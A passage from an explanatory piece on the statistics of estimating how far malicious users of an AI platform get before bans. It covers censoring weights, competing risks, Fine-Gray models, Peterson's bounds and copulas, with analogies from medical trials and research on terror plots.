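| Novices left, and how many advance | 10, of whom 1 | 40, of whom 4 |
| Unweighted estimate | 33 of 50, or 66% | 12 of 50, or 24% |
| Weight of each capable attacker left | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/10 = 5 |
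| Weight of each novice left | 50/10 = 5 | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| Weighted estimate | (32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5)/100 = 45% | (8 × 5 + 4 × 1.25)/100 = 45% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimator gives the unweighted figures, 66% and 24%, because it spreads a banned account's weight across all accounts still open, regardless of attacker type. When the company bans a novice, part of that weight goes to capable attackers.

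The weighted figures come from inverse probability of censoring weighting, which counts each account still observed more heavily so that it stands in for similar accounts already banned. An account's weight is one divided by its estimated chance of having escaped a ban up to that point. If only 10 of 50 novices keep their accounts, that chance is one in five, so each remaining novice counts as five. The weights restore the original mix of 50 and 50, and the estimate returns to 45% in both versions. The weights of 1.25, 1.75 and 3.5 in the ten-account example follow the same rule, but that example records nothing about the attackers, so the estimated chance at each point is the same for all of them.

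The weighting cannot work if nobody has recorded which attackers are capable and which are novices. The company then knows only that half of its attackers kept their accounts, so it gives each remaining attacker a weight of 2. The estimates become 66 of 100 and 24 of 100, which are as wrong as before. The analyst cannot detect this error from the data, because a file showing that 33 of 50 remaining attackers moved laterally looks the same whether or not the banned ones were novices.

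Weighting by a trait that is recorded with some errors helps less than one might expect. A company could, for example, use the skill grade from Guru and colleagues' risk score as the recorded type. Suppose the grade is right for 80% of each type, while bans depend on attackers' real ability. In the version where novices bear most of the bans, weighting by the grade lowers the estimate only from 66% to 60%. In the other version, it raises the estimate only from 24% to 30%. The weighting removes barely a quarter of the error. In the first version, this is because the few capable attackers graded as novices are much more likely to keep their accounts than real novices, and then receive a novice's large weight.

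The result changes if the company bans people because of the grade. Attackers with the same grade then have the same chance of a ban whatever their real ability, so weighting by the grade gives 45% again, even though some grades are wrong. The most useful thing for a company to record is therefore the basis for its decisions, even if that is a poor measure of the attacker. This is the main reason to find out why the company closed each account.

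Weighting also requires that some attackers of every type remain unbanned. If the company bans all fifty capable attackers early, no weighting can make up for their absence. If it leaves one, that attacker counts as fifty. With the novices' contribution at 5%, the estimate is 55% if this one attacker moves laterally and 5% if not. The estimate is right on average but too variable to be useful in any single case. A company that is very good at catching its most dangerous users will therefore have little data for estimating how far they would have got.

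### Weights that change over time

Real accounts do not come in two fixed types. An attacker may look harmless for a week and then start mapping a victim's internal network, which makes both a ban and lateral movement more likely. The weights therefore have to follow the record from day to day. If b<sub>s</sub> is the estimated chance that the company bans an account on day s, given everything recorded on it until then, the weight of an account still open after day t is

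w(t) = 1/[(1 − b<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − b<sub>2</sub>) × ... × (1 − b<sub>t</sub>)].

An invented account has a 5% chance of a ban on each of four quiet days and a 30% chance on each of the next two, after the mapping starts. Its chance of still being open after those six days is 0.95⁴ × 0.7², or about 0.40. If it is still open, it counts as 1/0.40, or 2.5, accounts, because it also represents attackers who behaved the same way, most of whom have been banned by then. The daily chances can be estimated with a discrete-time model like the earlier one, with the ban as the event. Kaplan and Meier noted that a researcher can swap the roles of deaths and losses in this way.

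Weighting is more complicated than adding network mapping to the hazard model as a trait, but it avoids the need for a second model. With mapping as a trait, the hazard model would give separate hazards for attackers who have started mapping and those who have not. To estimate a share of all attackers, the analyst would then also need to predict who starts mapping and when.

Very large weights make the estimate unstable, so analysts usually stabilize them. *Analysis of RCTs in the presence of non-compliance* (Yiannoutsos, 2018) describes the procedure for patients who switch treatments during a trial. The researcher estimates the chance of switching twice, first from what was known at the start and then adding everything learned since, and uses the ratio as the weight. For accounts, traits known on the first day therefore cancel out. In the example of capable attackers and novices, the stabilized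 weights would all be 1, so the analyst would have to adjust for attacker type another way, for instance by estimating each group separately and averaging the two in their original proportions.

### The AIDS trial and later uses

The best-known application concerns a trial that compared two treatments for preventing a form of pneumonia in people with AIDS, the antibiotic bactrim and inhaled pentamidine. Bactrim delayed the pneumonia significantly, but survival did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.32). Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial*, suspected that the survival comparison had missed a real benefit, because a large fraction of the patients had switched to the other drug or stopped treatment.

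Robins and Finkelstein treated each patient as censored on the day the patient first switched or stopped drugs. Patients may change drugs because their health is getting worse, so this censoring is unlikely to be independent. Robins and Finkelstein therefore used health measurements taken during the trial to weight the patients who stayed on their drug, and applied the weights to the Kaplan-Meier estimator and a regression model. The weighted analysis produced evidence that bactrim does improve survival.

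The uncorrected result correctly estimated the effect of assigning patients to bactrim when many of them will not stay on it, while the weighted result estimates the effect if they all stayed. Progression with bans differs from progression without bans in much the same way. The correction also depends on the health measurements capturing every reason for switching drugs that affects survival. The trial data were more complete than records of banned accounts, because researchers kept recording deaths after patients changed drugs, whereas an AI company generally can't see what attackers do after it bans them.

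Medical researchers still use the method. *Cardiovascular Hazards of Abacavir- Versus Tenofovir-Containing Antiretroviral Therapies* compares HIV drugs by censoring patients when they switch, with weights updated every month and a separate switching model for each drug. An AI company might need one model of bans for its coding agent and another for its chat product, if it monitors them differently. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) adjusts for the recorded causes of censoring and also measures how much the curve would change if unrecorded causes were at work.

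Neither Guru and colleagues nor Verizon's analysts apply any of these methods to the banned accounts. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) uses survival curves for a different question, how long people who joined the social network Gettr stayed active there. Its Kaplan-Meier curves, with Greenwood's standard errors, show that the 454 verified users whom Twitter had suspended stayed active longer than the 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the suspended users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. The bans came before the period of observation, and the researchers could see what suspended users did afterwards because they looked at a second platform. The figures cover only people who joined Gettr, so they don't show what share of all suspended users carried on somewhere else.

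*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis to study how long a company should keep watching for a known sign of an attack, such as a malicious web address. The first sighting came an average of 83 days after a sign's entry was created, but that average covers only the 5,789 entries with a sighting, out of about 14 million. A survival curve for all entries would have to count the rest as censored, because they had no sighting in the two years of data.

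## Counting a ban as one way an attack ends

An analyst who treats a ban as an outcome does not have to guess what banned attackers would have done. The analyst follows each account until the attacker moves laterally, the company bans the account, or the attacker gives up, and records which happens first. The analyst then estimates progression with bans, the chance that lateral movement comes first. A ban is a competing event in this analysis, so an account that the company banned during preparation counts as a complete record.

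Medical researchers make the same choice about some events that cut a record short. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2020), a study of how to estimate side effects in drug trials, counts death as a competing event. It also counts ending treatment early if researchers then stop recording side effects, because patients usually end treatment for reasons related to the disease or the therapy. By the same rule, a ban for malicious activity is a competing event because it is a response to the attack. An account still open when the analyst copies the data remains a censored record, because the copying date is unrelated to the attacker.

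### From daily hazards to cumulative incidence

The method starts with a separate hazard for each kind of event, called a cause-specific hazard. Let U be the day of the first event on an account and K its kind. The cause-specific hazard for kind k is

h<sub>k</sub>(t) = Pr[U = t, K = k | U ≥ t],

the chance that this event happens on day t to an account that has had no event before. If the risk set holds n<sub>t</sub> accounts, and on day t a<sub>t</sub> attackers move laterally, the company bans b<sub>t</sub> accounts and g<sub>t</sub> attackers give up, the three estimates are a<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub> and g<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>.

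The analyst then works out the share of accounts with no event of any kind by the end of day t:

G(t) = (1 − (a<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub>) × ... × (1 − (a<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>)/n<sub>t</sub>).

To move laterally on day t, an attacker must get through day t − 1 without any event and then move. The chance of that is G(t − 1) × a<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>. Adding these chances over the days gives the cumulative incidence of lateral movement,

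F(t) = G(0) × a<sub>1</sub>/n<sub>1</sub> + G(1) × a<sub>2</sub>/n<sub>2</sub> + ... + G(t − 1) × a<sub>t</sub>/n<sub>t</sub>,

where G(0) is 1. This is the Aalen-Johansen estimator, and F(t) estimates progression with bans by day t.

In the earlier example of ten accounts, three attackers moved laterally on days 4, 7 and 10, and the company banned the other seven accounts. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of progression without bans was 65%.

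| Day | Hazard of lateral movement | Share with no event before that day | Added to the Aalen-Johansen estimate | Added to the Kaplan-Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Total | | | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Both methods use the same three hazards but apply them to different shares of the attackers. On day 10, the company has already banned six of the ten accounts and two attackers have moved, so the Aalen-Johansen estimator applies the hazard of 1/2 to the remaining 20%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator applies it to 70%, its estimate of the share of attackers who would not yet have moved if there had been no bans.

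The total of 30% equals 3 of 10 because the analyst has followed every account to an event. The formula becomes useful when some records are incomplete. Suppose the company had not banned the accounts that drop out on days 2 and 3, and their records end there only because the accounts were that new when the analyst copied the data. Those two attackers might still move laterally. The three contributions then become 1/8 each, and the estimate rises to 37.5%.

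The cumulative incidences and the share of attackers still active also add up to 100%. By day 10, 30% of the ten attackers have moved laterally, the company has banned 60%, and 10% are still active. If the analyst instead uses Kaplan-Meier for each outcome and treats the other as censoring, the estimates for day 10 are 65% for lateral movement and 71% for a ban. These cannot both describe one platform, because they add up to more than 100%.

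Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, note that one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate is never below the cumulative incidence, and that the two are close only when competing events are rare. *Estimating Loss to Follow-Up in HIV-Infected Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy* shows this in patient data. Among patients in Zambia who began treatment with very weak immune systems, an estimated 29.3% had dropped out of care after three and a half years when deaths were treated as censoring, compared with 22.9% when deaths were treated as a competing event. In Switzerland, where few patients died, the two methods nearly agreed. Bans on an AI platform may be far more common than deaths in either group, in which case the choice of method would matter much more.

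### One thousand accounts

A larger invented example includes attackers who give up. The company has complete records of 1,000 malicious accounts. Stage 1 is preparation, stage 2 is initial access, and stage 3 is lateral movement.

| | Accounts at the start | Attacker advances | Company bans the account | Attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Stage 2 | 400 | 120 | 240 | 40 |

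With bans in place, 120 of 1,000 attackers progressed, or 12%. Calculating this requires no assumption about the 740 banned attackers. The other figures an analyst could get from the same table depend on which events they treat as censoring.

| Treatment of bans and giving up | Stage 1 to stage 2 | Stage 2 to stage 3 | Estimated progression to stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are outcomes | 400/1,000 = 40% | 120/400 = 30% | 12% |
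| Bans are censoring, giving up is an outcome | 400/500 = 80% | 120/160 = 75% | 60% |
| Both are censoring | 400/400 = 100% | 120/120 = 100% | 100% |

The 60% is an estimate of progression without bans. In stage 1, four attackers advance for each one who gives up. If the 500 banned attackers would have split the same way, 400 of them would have advanced and 100 would have given up, so 800 attackers would have reached stage 2. Three quarters of those, or 600, would have reached stage 3.

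This calculation assumes that bans are independent of how attackers would have fared. It also assumes constant relative hazards, meaning that the ratio of advancing to giving up stays the same throughout a stage. The second assumption is necessary because the table has no dates. Suppose all 100 attackers who give up in stage 1 do so in the first week, the company then bans 500 of the remaining 900 at random, and the other 400 advance in the second week. Without bans, all 900 would have advanced, or 90% rather than 80%. If instead 400 attackers advance in the first week, the company bans 500 of the remaining 600 at random, and the last 100 give up, only 40% would have advanced without bans. With daily records, the analyst could measure how the ratio changes instead of assuming it is constant, but would still have to assume that bans are independent.

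The 100% is absurd as an estimate of what attackers would do if nobody banned them. Treating giving up as censoring leaves advancing as the only way out of a stage, so under that assumption everyone eventually advances. An analyst can make this mistake by marking every account that did not advance as censored. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives a similar example with five hip-replacement patients, three of whom need a second operation on the joint while two die without one. Only 60% have had the second operation, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 100% if the last operation comes after both deaths.

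The 60% estimate also depends on correctly identifying which attackers gave up. An attacker may give up weeks before the company finds and bans the account, and the file then ends in a ban. Suppose this is true of 100 of the 500 bans in stage 1 and 40 of the 240 in stage 2. Correctly sorted, 200 attackers gave up in stage 1 and 80 in stage 2. The estimate of progression without bans then falls from 60% to 400/600 × 120/200 = 40%. Progression with bans stays at 12%, because the reclassified attackers still did not reach stage 3. To limit this error, the company would have to record the dates of both the last malicious request and the ban, and the analyst would need a rule for how long a silence counts as giving up.

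### The dispute over a world without bans

Estimating progression with bans takes much less guesswork, so an analyst might decide to estimate nothing else. The argument for doing so comes from statisticians who study causes of death. They do not discuss account bans, but their argument applies to any estimate of what would happen if a competing event were impossible.

According to Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, Bernoulli asked in 1760 what would happen if certain causes of death disappeared, and researchers have debated the question ever since. A common approach is to imagine that each person has a separate date of death for every cause and dies on the earliest one. In 1978, Prentice and colleagues objected that this approach rests on unwarranted assumptions, that the imagined dates have no physical meaning, and that the data cannot determine how those dates are distributed.

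Andersen and colleagues support the last point with two models that fit any set of records equally well. In a simplified version for accounts, T is the day on which an attacker would move laterally and C the day on which the company would ban the account. In one model the two days are related:

Pr[T > s, C > u] = exp(1 − as − bu − e<sup>as + bu</sup>).

In the second model, lateral movement and a ban are independent, with hazards a(1 + e<sup>(a + b)t</sup>) and b(1 + e<sup>(a + b)t</sup>). Both models give the same two hazards among accounts that are still open, so no amount of data on first events can distinguish them. With the illustrative values a = 0.02 and b = 0.08, progression by day 15 with bans is 20% in both models. Without bans, it is 48% in the first and 63% in the second.

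*Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models* (Andersen and Keiding, 2012) proposes three principles for checking whether a quantity has a practical meaning. A 2010 blog post of the same title lists them from an earlier version of the paper: do not condition on the future, do not regard people as at risk after they have died, and "stick to this world". Estimates of how far attackers would get without bans break the third principle.

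Using the published records also breaks the rule against conditioning on the future, because they include an account only if the company later bans it. Estimating how far attackers get with bans in place takes far fewer assumptions than estimating how far they would get without bans, but it still requires a count of the malicious accounts that the company never banned.

Young and colleagues reply that researchers can legitimately study a hypothetical world if they define it as the result of an intervention and state the conditions for estimating it. The first two conditions, which weighting also needs, are that bans are independent of later progress after accounting for everything on record, and that some attackers of every kind keep their accounts. The third, consistency, is that attackers who kept their accounts behaved as they would have on a platform that bans nobody.

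Young and colleagues concede that researchers cannot test these conditions with the data, and that consistency is doubtful if nobody can describe the intervention. In studies of infections caught in hospital, discharge is a competing event, and it is easier to imagine preventing than death. A hospital could keep some patients longer, but it would almost never keep those who have clearly recovered. Bans are similar, because a company would hardly leave an account open if it could see someone using it to encrypt a hospital's files, so it would have no records of what such attackers do next.

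Andersen and colleagues make an exception for people who leave a study because they emigrate. They call the population without that kind of censoring "not entirely hypothetical", since emigrants go on living and eventually die somewhere else. A banned attacker is more like an emigrant than like someone who has died. The objection is therefore much weaker if the event is lateral movement by any means, not only with the help of the banned account, although estimating its probability still requires untestable assumptions.

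Some models of cyberattacks treat an interruption as a setback. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) represents an attack as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. When the defender detects something and responds, the attacker returns to an earlier step or the beginning. In such a model, a ban could send the attacker back to preparation with a new account, whereas in a competing-events model it ends the attack.

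An analyst can also consider a less extreme change than abolishing bans. Andersen and colleagues suggest asking, for example, how life expectancy would change if deaths from heart disease in middle age were halved and other death rates stayed the same. In the 1,000-account example, halving the hazard of a ban changes the ratio of advancing to being banned to giving up from 400:500:100 to 400:250:100 in stage 1, and from 120:240:40 to 120:120:40 in stage 2. Progression through both stages is then 400/750 × 120/280, or about 23%. This still assumes that the other hazards would not change, but it describes a policy a company could adopt.

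Progression with bans has its own weakness, because it can change even when attackers behave the same way. Young and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug that instantly kills every prostate cancer patient through heart disease. Nobody on the drug dies of prostate cancer, so the drug appears to protect patients if only prostate cancer deaths are counted.

The paper then analyses a real trial of oestrogen therapy, with 125 patients on a high dose and 127 on placebo. One weighted estimate put the five-year risk of dying of prostate cancer on oestrogen at 0.78 times the risk on placebo. But the risk of dying of something else was 1.19 times as high, and the estimated ratio for prostate cancer if nobody had died of other causes was 0.98. The trial was too small to establish any of these effects, since all three intervals include 1. The estimates do suggest that the apparent protection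 may have come partly from patients dying of other causes first.

The same thing could happen when a company compares two of its models. A fall from 20% to 12% in progression with bans might mean that attackers get less far with the newer model, or only that the company bans them sooner. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, which for a company means publishing the cumulative incidence of bans next to that of lateral movement.

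### What a Fine-Gray model adds

An analyst may also want to know which attackers get furthest, for example whether those with coding agents reach lateral movement more often. With cause-specific hazards, this takes a separate regression for each kind of event. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* describes how to combine the fitted hazards into a cumulative incidence for any given set of traits. But no single coefficient gives a trait's overall effect on that incidence, because the trait may speed up both lateral movement and bans.

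The Fine-Gray model, which Fine and Gray proposed in 1999, provides such a coefficient. It uses the subdistribution hazard,

h̃<sub>t</sub> = Pr[lateral movement on day t | no lateral movement before day t],

where the condition includes accounts that the company has already banned. In the example of ten accounts, the risk set is therefore ten on day 4, nine on day 7 and eight on day 10. The product 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 is 0.7, which gives the correct cumulative incidence of 30%. The model assumes that a trait x multiplies this hazard by exp(βx) on every day. In continuous time, it follows that

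1 − F(t | x) = (1 − F(t | 0))<sup>exp(βx)</sup>.

Suppose 30% of attackers without coding agents reach lateral movement. If exp(β) for having a coding agent is 2, then 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of attackers with one do. This conversion is convenient for estimating what share of accounts reach a stage under current enforcement.

The coefficient depends on how often attackers are banned as well as how fast they move, so it does not measure speed. Suppose one group of attackers has daily hazards of 2% for lateral movement and 2% for a ban, while a second group has 3% and 12%. The second group moves laterally at 1.5 times the rate of the first while accounts are open, but in the long run only 3/15, or 20%, of its attackers do so before a ban, compared with 2/4, or 50%, of the first group. A Fine-Gray model fitted to the complete records would give the second group a negative coefficient, and a reader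 who took this as a measure of speed would wrongly conclude that the second group was slower.

Banned accounts stay in the risk set for the subdistribution hazard, although they can never produce an event. Keiding (2013), in *Event History Analysis*, calls this hazard "hardly interpretable" because it is the rate of dying from one cause among people who are alive or have already died from another. This breaks the principle that people are not at risk after they have died.

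Paul Allison, writing for the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, argues that the Fine-Gray model can mislead completely about causes, and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. Those hazards describe how fast attackers progress while their accounts are still open, but Young and colleagues would not accept them as measures of cause either. If a new tool helps the most capable attackers move laterally in the first week, those still trying in the second week are a less capable group than they would have been without it. The hazard in the second week may then be lower with the tool than without it, even if the tool never slows anyone down. Young and colleagues therefore recommend comparing cumulative risks when the question is about causes.

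### Terror plots that end in arrest or attack

Research on terrorism has a similar problem, because the police arrest most known plotters before they can attack. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), Edward H. Kaplan used federal prosecutions and an earlier study to identify 35 plots with specific plans to attack Americans. Of these, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempt.

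Nobody knows exactly when most plots began, so Kaplan searched court records and news reports for an earliest and a latest plausible start date, and found both for 30 plots. In a conspiracy that began in a California prison, one plotter told another to recruit and arm a team in December 2004, and a third was researching a target online by 19 May 2005. The arrest date was 31 August 2005, so the plot lasted between 104 and 273 days.

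Let S(x) be the chance that a plot lasts more than x days. If every start date between the earliest, e, and the latest, l, is equally likely, the likelihood of a plot that ends on day c is

(S(c − l) − S(c − e))/(l − e).

The numerator is the chance that the duration falls in the possible range. For the California plot, it is S(104) − S(273), or about 0.42 on the curve Kaplan eventually fitted.

The data are also truncated, because Kaplan included only plots that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. A plot against a New York synagogue began by 12 April 2011 at the latest. A plot that began on that day could enter the data only by ending within 79 days. Without a correction, late starters would make plots look too short. Kaplan therefore divided each plot's likelihood by the chance that a plot with its possible start dates would end within the study period,

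∫<sub>e</sub><sup>l</sup> (S(w<sub>1</sub> − x) − S(w<sub>2</sub> − x)) dx/(l − e),

where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the first and last days of that period. The best estimate of S is the curve that makes the product of these ratios over all 30 plots as large as possible.

In the appendix, Kaplan compares several curves. The simplest has a constant hazard and gives a mean of 282 days, but it fits significantly worse than a model with two phases, one for choosing a target and a method and one for arranging and carrying out the attack. Kaplan settled on a version in which both phases have the same average length:

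S(x) = (1 + μx)e<sup>−μx</sup>.

The estimate of μ is 0.00741 per day, so the mean duration, 2/μ, is 270 days, with a standard error of about 41 days. Under the model, 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days. An estimate that assumes no particular curve gives almost the same mean, 268 days.

An AI company could use the same method for accounts. It may know only that an attack began between two dates, and its published records cover only bans within a certain period.

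But the 270 days do not show how long plots would have lasted without arrests. Kaplan measures the time until attack or arrest, "whichever comes first", so a plot that police stopped after 270 days enters the likelihood in the same way as one that ended in an attack after 270 days, rather than as a censored observation. If police had always made their arrests the day before the planned attack, the mean without arrests would be only slightly longer. If arrests were independent of the plotters' progress and both hazards were constant, then with attacks making up a fifth of all endings, the mean time to an attack would be 270/0.2, or 1,350 days. The second figure is only a rough illustration, since Kaplan rejected a constant hazard, but both cases are compatible with a mean of 270 days.

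The endpoint is the right one for Kaplan's purpose. CISAC's *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2012), the announcement of a talk at Stanford, explains that he models plots as customers in a queue and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. An arrest completes the service, while a plot that ends in a successful attack leaves the queue unserved. Either way the plot no longer needs an agent, so the number of plots in progress depends on how long they last under actual policing. With about 3.06 plots a year lasting 0.74 years each, an average of 2.26 were under way at any time. Allowing for the five plots without usable start dates raises this to 2.64.

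Kaplan notes that this number leaves out plots that ended on their own, much as records of banned accounts leave out attackers who gave up unnoticed. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, includes some of these among its 121 plots. It classes a plot as failed if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds, and as foiled if someone intervened, and a plot can be both. Sixteen plots involved a failure, and 82% were at least partly foiled. The count of failures may understate how often plotters give up, because the data come from public sources, and a plotter who quietly loses interest may never appear in them.

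START also recorded how far each plot had got when it was discovered and when it ended. The authorities or others discovered 61 plots while the plotters were only communicating their intent. Of these, 13 ended at that stage and 21 while the plotters were trying to acquire weapons or other means. Another 14 continued until the plotters had a complete plan, probably so that the police could collect evidence, and 12 reached the final stage. In most of those 12 cases, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the plotters to use them. The stage at which these plots ended therefore depended on police decisions as well as on the plotters' ability. Similarly, if a company knowingly left an account open to learn more about an attacker, the stage the attacker reached would depend partly on the company's decision. If the attacker then reached lateral movement, the account would count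 towards progression with bans, although the company could have closed it during preparation.

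## Giving a range when the correction cannot be tested

An analyst who has no good reason to assume that bans are independent of progress can report a range for how far attackers would get without bans, instead of one corrected figure. In the invented table of 1,000 accounts, where the corrected figure was 60%, the range is 12% to 86%. Economists call this partial identification. The main argument for it is a proof that data on times and outcomes alone cannot test the independence assumption.

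### Why the records always fit independent bans

The previous section gave two models that produce identical records, although bans are related to progress in one and independent of it in the other. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that such a twin always exists. Whatever the true relation between the day of lateral movement and the day of a ban, some pair of independent days would produce exactly the same records. Tsiatis wrote about laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death, but the idea of the proof works for accounts too:

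1. For each day, take the hazard of lateral movement and the hazard of a ban among the accounts still open. Suppose there are so many accounts that both are known exactly.
2. Invent a population in which each attacker draws a day of lateral movement at random, using the first set of hazards. Draw a day for the ban separately, using the second set.
3. Because the two draws are separate, the attackers whose accounts are still open on any day are a fair sample of all those who have not yet moved. The hazards among open accounts are therefore the ones used in the draws, which are the observed ones.
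4. Two populations with the same two hazards on every day have the same shares of accounts moving, banned and still open on every day. The invented population therefore reproduces the records.

One of Tsiatis's examples shows how wrong the independent twin can be. Applied to accounts, with T the day of lateral movement and C the day of the ban, it is

Pr[T > s, C > u] = exp(−0.1s − 0.2u − 0.02su).

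Without bans, the chance of no lateral movement by day 10 is exp(−1), so progression is 63%. Among open accounts, the hazard of lateral movement on day t is 0.1 + 0.02t. An analyst who assumes independence adds up these hazards and gets exp(−2) for the chance of no movement, so estimated progression is 86%. The estimate is too high because, in this example, attackers who would move early tend to be the ones the company would ban late.

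Because an independent model can always be made to fit, Tsiatis warns researchers not to take a good fit as evidence of independence.

### The widest range the records allow

Peterson worked out in 1976 what the records do establish. Let U be the day of the first event on an account and K its kind, as before. The bounds, which Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025) use in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, are

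Pr[U ≤ t, K = lateral movement] ≤ Pr[T ≤ t] ≤ Pr[U ≤ t].

The lower bound counts only attackers with recorded lateral movement, so it equals progression with bans. The upper bound also counts everyone whose account had ended by day t, so it excludes only attackers whose accounts were still open and who had certainly not moved laterally.

By day 10 in the example of ten accounts, three attackers had moved laterally, the company had banned six, and one account was still open. Without bans, between 30% and 90% of the attackers would therefore have moved laterally by then. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 65% and the constant-hazard estimate of 37% both lie inside this range and are consistent with the records.

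In the table of 1,000 accounts, 120 attackers reached stage 3, 140 gave up, and the company banned 740. Without bans, the share reaching stage 3 would be between 12%, if none of the 740 would have got there, and 86% (860 of 1,000), if all of them would have. The upper bound is below 100% only because the analyst accepts that the 140 had given up. In the version of this example where another 140 attackers had given up before their bans, the upper bound falls to 72%.

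The range is 74 percentage points wide because the company banned 74% of the accounts before stage 3. Collecting more accounts with the same mix of outcomes would barely narrow it, because with 1,000 accounts, sampling error adds only about two points at each end.

In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson describe Peterson's bounds as pointwise sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds for a single day are possible without further assumptions. They add that the bounds are not sharp for the curve as a whole. In the ten-account example, the upper bound is 80% on day 9 and 90% on day 10. A curve that reached 80% on day 9 and stayed there would lie within both bounds but contradict the records, because another attacker moved on day 10.

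### How different would the banned attackers have to be?

Between the two extremes, an analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to see how the estimate depends on the difference between banned and unbanned attackers. The analyst assumes that banned attackers would have been k times as likely to reach stage 3 as comparable attackers whose accounts stayed open, then recalculates the estimate for different values of k.

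In the 1,000-account table, 80% of the unbanned attackers got through stage 1 and 75% of those in stage 2 got through that. If k is 1, 60% of the 500 attackers banned in stage 1 would have reached stage 3, which is 300, as would 75% of the 240 banned in stage 2, which is 180. That makes 480, so for other values of k the share is

(120 + 480k)/1,000.

| k | Banned attackers who would have reached stage 3 | Progression without bans |
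|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 740 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 240 of 740 | 36% |
| 1 | 480 of 740 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 600 of 740 | 72% |

A single k cannot exceed 1.33, because at that value every attacker banned in stage 2 would have gone on. The share is 76% when k is 1.33. The upper bound of 86% requires a separate k for each stage, 1.67 for bans in stage 1 and 1.33 for bans in stage 2.

Separate values are also more realistic if filters catch mostly beginners in stage 1, while investigators catch the attackers closest to moving on in stage 2. With k at 0.5 for stage 1 and 1.25 for stage 2, the share is (120 + 150 + 225)/1,000, or about 50%. The two errors partly cancel, so the result is close to the uncorrected one, which assumes k is 1.

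Evidence from outside the ordinary records could narrow the range for k. Suppose a backlog left 50 accounts open after the company's filters had flagged them during preparation, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the attackers looked. If 15 of the 50 reached stage 3, their rate would be 30%, compared with 60% among comparable unbanned attackers, which would suggest a k of about 0.5 for bans in stage 1. Reports from victims could raise the lower bound. If investigators traced 74 of the 740 banned attackers to later lateral movement with other tools, at least 194 of the 1,000 attackers (19%) would have reached that stage without bans. This assumes that losing an account never helps an attacker.

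### Copulas and the price of a single answer

With exact dates, an analyst can vary the relation between the two times directly. The usual tool is a copula, a formula that links two random quantities without fixing how either is distributed on its own. *Estimates of marginal survival for dependent competing risks* (Zheng and Klein, 1995) presents an estimator that generalizes Kaplan-Meier. The analyst specifies the copula in advance and then estimates the distribution of each time from the records.

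The calculation is simple for a large family called Archimedean copulas. Let S(t) be the chance of no lateral movement by day t if no ban intervenes, B(t) the chance of no ban by day t if the attacker never moves laterally, and G(t) the share of accounts with neither event. The copula says that

φ(G(t)) = φ(S(t)) + φ(B(t)),

where φ is a decreasing function that the analyst chooses. On a day with a lateral movement and no ban, B does not change, so the whole change in φ(G) belongs to φ(S). Adding up these changes gives φ(S(t)).

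In the ten-account example, G falls from 0.8 to 0.7 on day 4, from 0.5 to 0.4 on day 7 and from 0.2 to 0.1 on day 10. With φ(u) = −log u, the two times are independent and S(10) = 0.35, the Kaplan-Meier result. With φ(u) = 1/u − 1, the two times are positively dependent. φ(G) then rises by 0.18, 0.5 and 5 on those days, a total of 5.68, so S(10) = 1/6.68 = 0.15 and progression is 85%.

Statisticians often measure the strength of such a link with Kendall's τ. Take any two attackers and ask whether the one who would move laterally first is also the one the company would ban first. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs for which this is true minus the share for which it is false. These estimates all use the Clayton family of copulas, to which φ(u) = 1/u − 1 belongs:

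| Kendall's τ | How bans relate to speed | Progression without bans by day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The company would always ban faster attackers later | 30% |
| −1/3 | It would tend to ban them later | 46% |
| 0 | No relation | 65% |
| 1/3 | It would tend to ban them sooner | 85% |
| 1 | It would always ban them sooner | 90% |

The estimates cover Peterson's entire range, from 30% to 90%. A copula therefore gives a single answer only if the analyst already knows how closely bans follow progress.

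Czado and Van Keilegom (2021), in *Dependent censoring based on copulas*, show that stronger assumptions can remove this requirement. They assume that both times follow standard curves with a few adjustable parameters, such as the log-normal or Weibull, and that the copula belongs to a chosen family. Under certain conditions, the records then also determine the strength of the link. For example, censoring has hardly affected the earliest records, so they show how the true curve begins. If the curve has a known form, its beginning determines the rest, and the later records then show how censoring is related to the event.

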